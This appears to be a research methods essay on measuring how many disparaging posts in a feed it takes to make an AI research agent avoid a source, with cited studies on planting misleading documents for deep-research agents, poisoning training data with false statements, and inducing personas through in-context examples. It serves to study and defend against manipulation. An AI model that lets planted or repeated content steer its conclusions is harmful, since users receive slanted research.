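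A few feeds should also contain a good reason to avoid Tarn, such as an auditor's notice withdrawing its housing figures. An agent that ignores both the insults and the notice is failing to use the feed at all, so it shouldn't count as robust.

### What counts as one post

A count of posts is meaningful only if the posts are comparable. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave models the same content divided into different numbers of records. Splitting the content into more records increased its influence by 10 to 33 percentage points, and merging separate records reduced it by 9 to 32 points. In the Tarn experiment, one unit is therefore a post of 30 to 40 words from one account, making one complaint.

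Repetition is harder to control. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave models up to ten documents that all opposed their initial answer to a yes-or-no question. Paraphrases of a single document changed more answers than distinct documents did in all four models tested. In Llama 3.1 70B, paraphrases changed 69.8% of answers and distinct documents changed 62.9%, though with one or two documents, the distinct ones changed more. It is hard to write 31 different empty complaints about a research institute, so higher doses will contain more repetition, which may explain part of the curve's shape. Researchers can check this by comparing two feeds with seven disparaging posts each, one with seven different complaints and the other with seven versions of the same complaint.

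The wording of the posts also matters. Baumann and Starnini simulated four political posts spreading through networks of agents. The fraction of agents that had to start sharing a post before it spread widely differed between posts by a factor of 2.6 in one kind of network and 3.5 in another. A curve measured with one set of posts may not hold for others, so the Tarn experiment needs several sets, written by different people.

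### Count, share and position

In a feed of 40 posts, seven disparaging posts are also 17.5% of the feed. As long as the feed's length is fixed, count and share rise together and no analysis can separate them. Four extra conditions can:

| | 40 posts | 80 posts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 disparaging | 17.5% | 8.75% |
| 14 disparaging | 35% | 17.5% |

If the effect depends on the number of disparaging posts, the two feeds in each row will have the same effect. If it depends on their proportion, 7 disparaging posts in a feed of 40 will have the same effect as 14 in a feed of 80. The effect may depend partly on each, as it did for the agents deciding whether to share what their neighbours had shared. An 80-post feed could also change the agent's choices simply because it is longer, so each length needs its own version without disparaging posts.

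Shuffling the posts doesn't fully separate the effect of position from the effect of dose, because a higher dose makes the last post more likely to be disparaging. The last post is disparaging in 2.5% of runs when the feed contains one disparaging post and in 78% when it contains 31. An agent that responded only to the last post would therefore still avoid Tarn more often as the dose rose. Researchers can prevent this by always putting ordinary posts in the first and last three positions. They can then test position separately by placing seven disparaging posts together near the beginning or end.

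When an agent reads content may matter more than where that content appears in a list. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted documents supporting a false conclusion among the material available to "deep research" agents, which search, read and write long reports. Whether the documents came first or last in the search results made almost no difference (66.2% and 64.5% of reports adopted the false conclusion). But agents that saw the documents just before writing adopted it in 85.5% of reports, compared with 40.5% for agents that saw them before starting their research. In the Tarn experiment, the agent always reads the feed at the same step.

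### The other posts in the feed

If disparaging posts replaced posts about the weather, a higher dose would also mean more mentions of Tarn, and mentions can have an effect of their own. In Zheng and colleagues' product tests, which product the reviews discussed mattered far more than what they said about it. Praising the inferior product raised the probability of choosing it by 19.2 points, and criticizing it raised that probability by 17.1. Criticizing the better product lowered the probability of choosing it by only 2.4 points.

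Every feed in the main experiment therefore contains 31 posts that mention Tarn and nine that don't. At dose zero, all 31 are placebo posts, such as one about the institute moving its press office. Each disparaging post replaces a placebo post of the same length from the same account. An additional feed that never mentions Tarn makes it possible to measure the effect of the neutral mentions. Such effects can be substantial. Zheng and colleagues found that a neutral text about working arrangements raised models' preference for remote work by 7.9 points.

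Another arm replaces 7 or 31 of the placebo posts with equally empty praise. If praise makes the agent use Tarn more and disparagement makes it use Tarn less, the agent is following the opinion expressed. If both make it use Tarn less, it may be reacting to emotional language, or to a feed that looks like a campaign. If both make it use Tarn more, the cause may be the mere exposure effect, in which people like something better simply because it is familiar. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (a 2026 study of simulated social media) separates this effect from the tendency to believe repeated claims by comparing ratings of truth with ratings of other qualities. Researchers could likewise ask some copies of the agent how accurate Tarn is and others how likeable it is.

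### Copying and resetting the agent

People can't unread 31 hostile posts, so researchers who want to compare doses must use different people for each dose, or show the same people several doses and accept that the earlier ones may affect the later ones. With an agent, they can stop the task just before the agent opens the feed, save its context, memory and files, and start six copies from that point. Each copy reads a different one of the six feeds. Each larger dose includes all the disparaging posts from the dose below it, so the feed with three contains the one from the previous feed plus two more. Everything else in the feeds stays in the same order.

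Copying also lets researchers measure an effect in a single situation. Suppose one disparaging post raises the average rate of leaving Tarn out by nine points. It may have raised the probability by about nine points on every task, or by 90 points on one task in ten. An experiment on people usually can't distinguish these cases, because each person responds only once from a given starting point. With 50 copies per dose on each task, the difference would be obvious.

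A reset has to cover everything the agent can change, which isn't possible on a live website. Hagar's software runs each trial in a separate process with a new temporary workspace, so no file can pass from one trial to the next.

### Checking what the agent read

Researchers should check the log to confirm that all 40 posts were in the agent's context when it chose its sources. If software assembles the feed, they should also compare the intended dose with the delivered dose. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* reports such a check for simulated feeds of four lengths. For the longest feeds, the recommendation system selected 30.4 to 30.8 posts on average, but individual feeds contained between 30 and 35.

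Researchers can check whether the agent took in the posts by asking a separate copy what the posts said about Tarn. Asking the copy that chooses the sources would draw its attention to the subject. Asking an agent which post influenced it is less useful. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document would most change its decision if removed, then removed each document in turn to find the right answer. The model was correct for 26% of questions, while guessing would have been right around 11% of the time, with about nine documents per question.

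### Immediate and delayed outcomes

The main outcome is whether Tarn appears among the four sources the agent chooses immediately after reading the feed. Other copies of the agent do ten more searches before choosing, and these can turn up Tarn's audit and other evidence of its quality. Zhu and colleagues' result suggests that the extra searches would weaken the feed's influence, since research agents were less likely to adopt a false conclusion they had encountered early. Some influence may remain, however. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) inserted misleading evidence into medical cases and found that models' extra belief in the wrong diagnosis persisted after all the original evidence had arrived. A third set of copies goes through the persistence test described earlier before choosing sources for a new report.

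### Versions, registration and a stopping rule

The researchers record the exact model version, such as the "gpt-5.6-sol-20260709" that Zheng and colleagues list, the harness release, and the reasoning settings. Reasoning settings can change the result. When Zheng and colleagues let Qwen3-32B reason before answering, the effect of reading favourable accounts on its decisions grew by 23.5 points. They tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 only with reasoning turned off, so their results for those models may not hold when it is on.

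Before the first run, the researchers register the estimand, the doses, the main outcome, the equation they will fit, the criteria for excluding a run and the rule for stopping. Checking the results after each of five equal batches and stopping at the first significant result would raise the risk of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. A safer rule is to continue until the margin of error on the slope is below 0.1 or the experiment reaches a fixed maximum number of runs, regardless of the estimated slope. Each batch contains all six doses in random order, so if the provider withdraws the model halfway through, the completed batches still form a balanced experiment.

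### From the results to a curve

The equation uses log-odds, as Hu and colleagues did for belief, because log-odds can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. If *p* is the probability that the agent leaves Tarn out, the left side of the equation is its log-odds. For a dose of *d* posts:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *t* + *b* × log₂(1 + *d*)

The intercept *a* is the model's starting point on a typical task without disparaging posts. The task effect *t* allows some tasks to start higher or lower. The slope *b* measures how strongly the model responds to the posts, and both *a* and *b* can differ between models. Adding 1 to the dose avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The doses are therefore chosen so that 1 + *d* doubles each time, from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

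Suppose the baseline is 20% and the slope is 0.5. The intercept is then ln(0.2 ÷ 0.8) = −1.39, and on a typical task:

| Disparaging posts | log₂(1 + *d*) | Log-odds | Reports that leave Tarn out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.39 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | −0.89 | 29% |
| 3 | 2 | −0.39 | 40% |
| 7 | 3 | 0.11 | 53% |
| 15 | 4 | 0.61 | 65% |
| 31 | 5 | 1.11 | 75% |

The first post adds nine points, while the last 16 posts together add about ten. The agent's susceptibility to seven posts is 53 − 20 = 33 points.

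The agent leaves Tarn out half the time when the log-odds are zero, which happens when log₂(1 + *d*) = 1.39 ÷ 0.5 = 2.77. The dose is then 2^2.77 − 1, or about six posts. The stopping rule allows a margin of error of up to 0.1 on the slope, and at that limit the dose could be anywhere between four and ten posts.

Researchers should publish the whole curve for each model, including the baseline. Zheng and colleagues tested a prompt that told models to evaluate material critically. It shrank the effect of negative accounts on the models' decisions by about 37%, but part of that reduction came from a shift in the baseline. With the prompt, models that read no accounts chose the less cautious option 34% of the time instead of 43%. In the Tarn experiment, a defence would be useless if it left the agent avoiding the institute 70% of the time at every dose, even though the slope would be zero.

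### Telling curves apart

The logarithmic curve is an assumption, and several others could start at 20% and end at 75%:

| Disparaging posts | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 20% | 29% | 40% | 53% | 65% | 75% |
| Square root | 20% | 28% | 35% | 45% | 59% | 75% |
| Linear | 20% | 22% | 25% | 32% | 47% | 75% |
| Threshold at ten posts | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 75% | 75% |
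| Saturating | 20% | 57% | 68% | 72% | 74% | 75% |

An experiment with only 0 and 31 posts couldn't distinguish the saturating, logarithmic, linear and threshold curves. Adding a dose of one post identifies the saturating curve, in which the first post produces most of the effect. At seven posts, the logarithmic and linear curves differ by about 20 points, and a dose of 15 posts separates the linear curve from the threshold curve. With doubling doses, researchers would learn only that the threshold lies between 7 and 15 posts, so they would need a second round of runs with, say, 9, 11 and 13 posts to locate it more precisely.

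The square-root curve comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They showed Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of questions answered in the manner of a particular personality, such as a psychopathic one, and measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same way. The probability stayed low at first, rose steeply and levelled off. They explain this as the model accumulating evidence about which personality it should adopt, with each further example counting for less:

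log-odds = *b* + γ × *N*^(1 − α)

*N* is the number of examples, *b* is the log-odds with none, γ is the strength of the evidence and α is how quickly it is discounted. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the new personality takes over:

*N** = (−*b* ÷ γ)^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

The square-root curve in the table (α = 0.5) reaches one half at about ten posts, while the logarithmic curve reaches it at six. The two curves are never more than eight points apart at the tested doses, so data from a small experiment could fit both well and leave the halfway dose uncertain.

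Bigelow and colleagues' equation closely predicted data left out of the fit (a correlation of 0.98). The researchers also changed the model's internal activity directly, which shifted the curve left or right, and the held-out data came from particular strengths of this intervention. The test therefore doesn't show that the equation can predict responses to much longer contexts or in other models. Their examples also looked like the model's own earlier answers, and a model has more reason to continue a pattern in its own answers than to agree with a stranger's posts.

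In the Tarn experiment, researchers could fit each curve to the results for 0, 1, 7 and 31 posts and see which best predicts the results for 3 and 15. They should also check whether the effect rises and then falls, which none of the five curves in the table allows for. A feed in which 31 of 40 posts attack the same institute may look so much like a campaign that the agent disregards it.

A smooth average can also hide sharp thresholds. Suppose there are five tasks, and on each the agent always uses Tarn until the number of disparaging posts reaches a limit, then never uses it. If the limits are 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 posts, the average rate of leaving Tarn out rises from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points, even though the change on each task is abrupt. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their equation to averages and point out that it fits the averages better than it fits the raw data. Running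 many copies of each task shows whether the agent's response on that task is gradual or abrupt.

### What existing experiments have found about dose

The closest existing experiment to the Tarn design is Zhu and colleagues' study of research agents, which tested zero to five misleading documents on 100 tasks. The agents ran on two open-source frameworks, each with three models. Without misleading documents, none of their reports adopted the false conclusion. With one document, 54.7% did, and with two to five, the rates were 59.5%, 61.0%, 60.3% and 58.3%. This pattern looks like the saturating curve. On the logarithmic curve with a slope of 0.5, going from one document to five would have raised the rate from 54.7% to about 73%.

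Google's Gemini Deep Research responded differently from the open-source agents. It adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three, and the rate stayed between 50% and 56% with more documents. An experiment that compared only zero and three documents would have missed this difference.

The open-source agents' curve may also have flattened because agents that found one document did not open the rest. The researchers varied how many documents were available, so the dose received may have risen more slowly than the dose assigned. If so, the agents may be more sensitive to extra documents than the curve suggests. The experiment also had no placebo documents. This hardly affects the jump from zero to one document, because an agent is unlikely to invent the same false conclusion by itself, but it leaves open how much of the effect depended on the documents'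 form. By default, they looked like research papers from prestigious institutions. When they looked like social media posts, adoption was 37.5%, compared with 61.0% for papers.

Naphade's results also suggest that small doses can be enough. When a model changed its answer to a question, it did so after an average of 1.3 to 1.5 distinct opposing documents. This average excludes the roughly one third of questions on which the answer never changed, even with up to ten documents, so the typical dose needed across all questions is higher. Models that began with one document on each side needed more additional evidence to change their answer.

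Banerjee and Moghaddas measured S-shaped curves for the influence of other agents. The curves nearly coincided when aligned at the points where acceptance reached one half. If this also held for posts in a feed, a change of topic would mainly shift the curve without changing its shape. But their prompt stated the number of endorsing peers, whereas an agent reading a feed has to notice how many posts agree.

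Other experiments vary the dose in training. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued training small models on Twitter posts, with junk making up between 0% and 100% of the text. By one definition, junk meant short, very popular posts, and the rest of the text was long posts that nobody had liked or shared. By another, a language model classified posts as junk for superficial topics and attention-seeking style. The table shows some of the results for Llama 3 8B.

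| Share of junk | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard science questions answered correctly, junk defined by popularity and length | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| The same questions, junk defined by content | 76.6 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 67.7 |
| Risk score on harmful requests, junk defined by popularity and length | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |

The first row falls faster as the share of junk grows. The second row stays flat until no good posts are left, and the third jumps between 20% and 50% junk and then stops rising. One treatment can evidently produce different curves for different outcomes. Some of the irregularity may be noise, since a questionnaire score for psychopathy fell from 39.7 to 29.4 as junk rose to 50%, then rose to 74.1 at 80%.

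The 0% condition shows why a zero dose should still include other content. The model answered 77.2% of the science questions correctly before this extra training, and 72.1% after training on the long, unpopular posts alone. Comparing the all-junk model with the original would have attributed a 20-point loss to junk, but comparing it with the 0% model gives a loss of 15 points. The total amount of text was also the same at every dose, so the experiment measured the effect of replacing long posts with junk, which might differ from the effect of adding junk to the same set of long posts.

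*Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) used a similar control. It added between 100 and 1,000 false statements per topic to the training data of very small models, and the same number of true statements to the comparison group's data. In a separate exploratory run about a game, the model made the false choice 54.5% of the time after 500 false statements and every time after 1,000, even though its training data also included 465 true statements on each topic. These results are weak evidence about feeds, because training changes the model itself.

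### Realism, choice and expiry

The Tarn experiment gains its precision by removing much of what happens when agents work. Its agent always opens the feed and reads all of it, and nobody replies to anything. By contrast, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, let 13 agents use Moltbook freely for a week, with about 400 sessions each. The agents met real posts by other people's agents, but the researchers couldn't choose those posts. Each configuration also had only one agent, so a chance encounter early in the week could have influenced all its later sessions. The researchers could attribute large differences to configuration, such as an average post length of 9 words for an agent told to speak rarely and 261 for one told to explain. They could not have detected a difference of a few points caused by one kind of post.

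Researchers can add realism in steps and check whether the dose-response curve changes. For example, they can deliver the feed through a tool, as a working harness would, instead of placing it in the user's message. When Zheng and colleagues did this with their passages, four of five models still moved in the expected directions, but Mistral Small became less cautious after reading about failures, the opposite of its earlier response. Researchers could later replace the invented posts with real ones, as Zheng and colleagues also did with opinions from Reddit. Replacing an opinion with its opposite moved models' choices by 28 to 56 points, depending on the topic.

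The dose is harder to control when agents choose what to read. If an agent sees 40 headlines and opens ten, the researcher can still randomize the headlines, but the agent decides its own dose. An agent that already distrusts Tarn may open more of the attacks. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) proposes a method for systems that select content partly by chance. For each selection, the researcher records one item that the system could have shown but didn't, and how likely that item was compared with the one it showed. Because chance decided between the two, the researcher can treat each selection as a small randomized experiment.

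Something similar should work for an agent's own choices. Researchers could restart the agent many times from the moment it sees the headlines, estimate how often it opens the attack and how often it opens a neutral post instead, and compare what it does after each. This would estimate a different effect from the one in the main experiment, because the attacks an agent opens may also be longer, funnier or better written than the neutral posts, and those qualities could influence it too. A company deciding whether to filter such posts may want this combined effect, but testing whether disparagement itself persuades the agent requires the matched placebo posts.

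The results also go out of date quickly. Zheng and colleagues' paper of September 2026 tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6, and Hagar's experiment in early October already used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6. Bigelow and colleagues' detailed curves describe a model from 2024. Nobody knows whether one model's slope predicts its successor's, so researchers have to repeat the measurement on each new model. They can save work by reusing the same tasks, posts and harness. They can also run each new model beside an old open-weight one, whose files they can store. If the old model's curve changes, something in the experiment has changed. They should also keep some of the posts private. Once the Tarn Institute and its critics are on the public web, a later model may have been trained on text about them, in which case its curve would no longer start from zero exposure.
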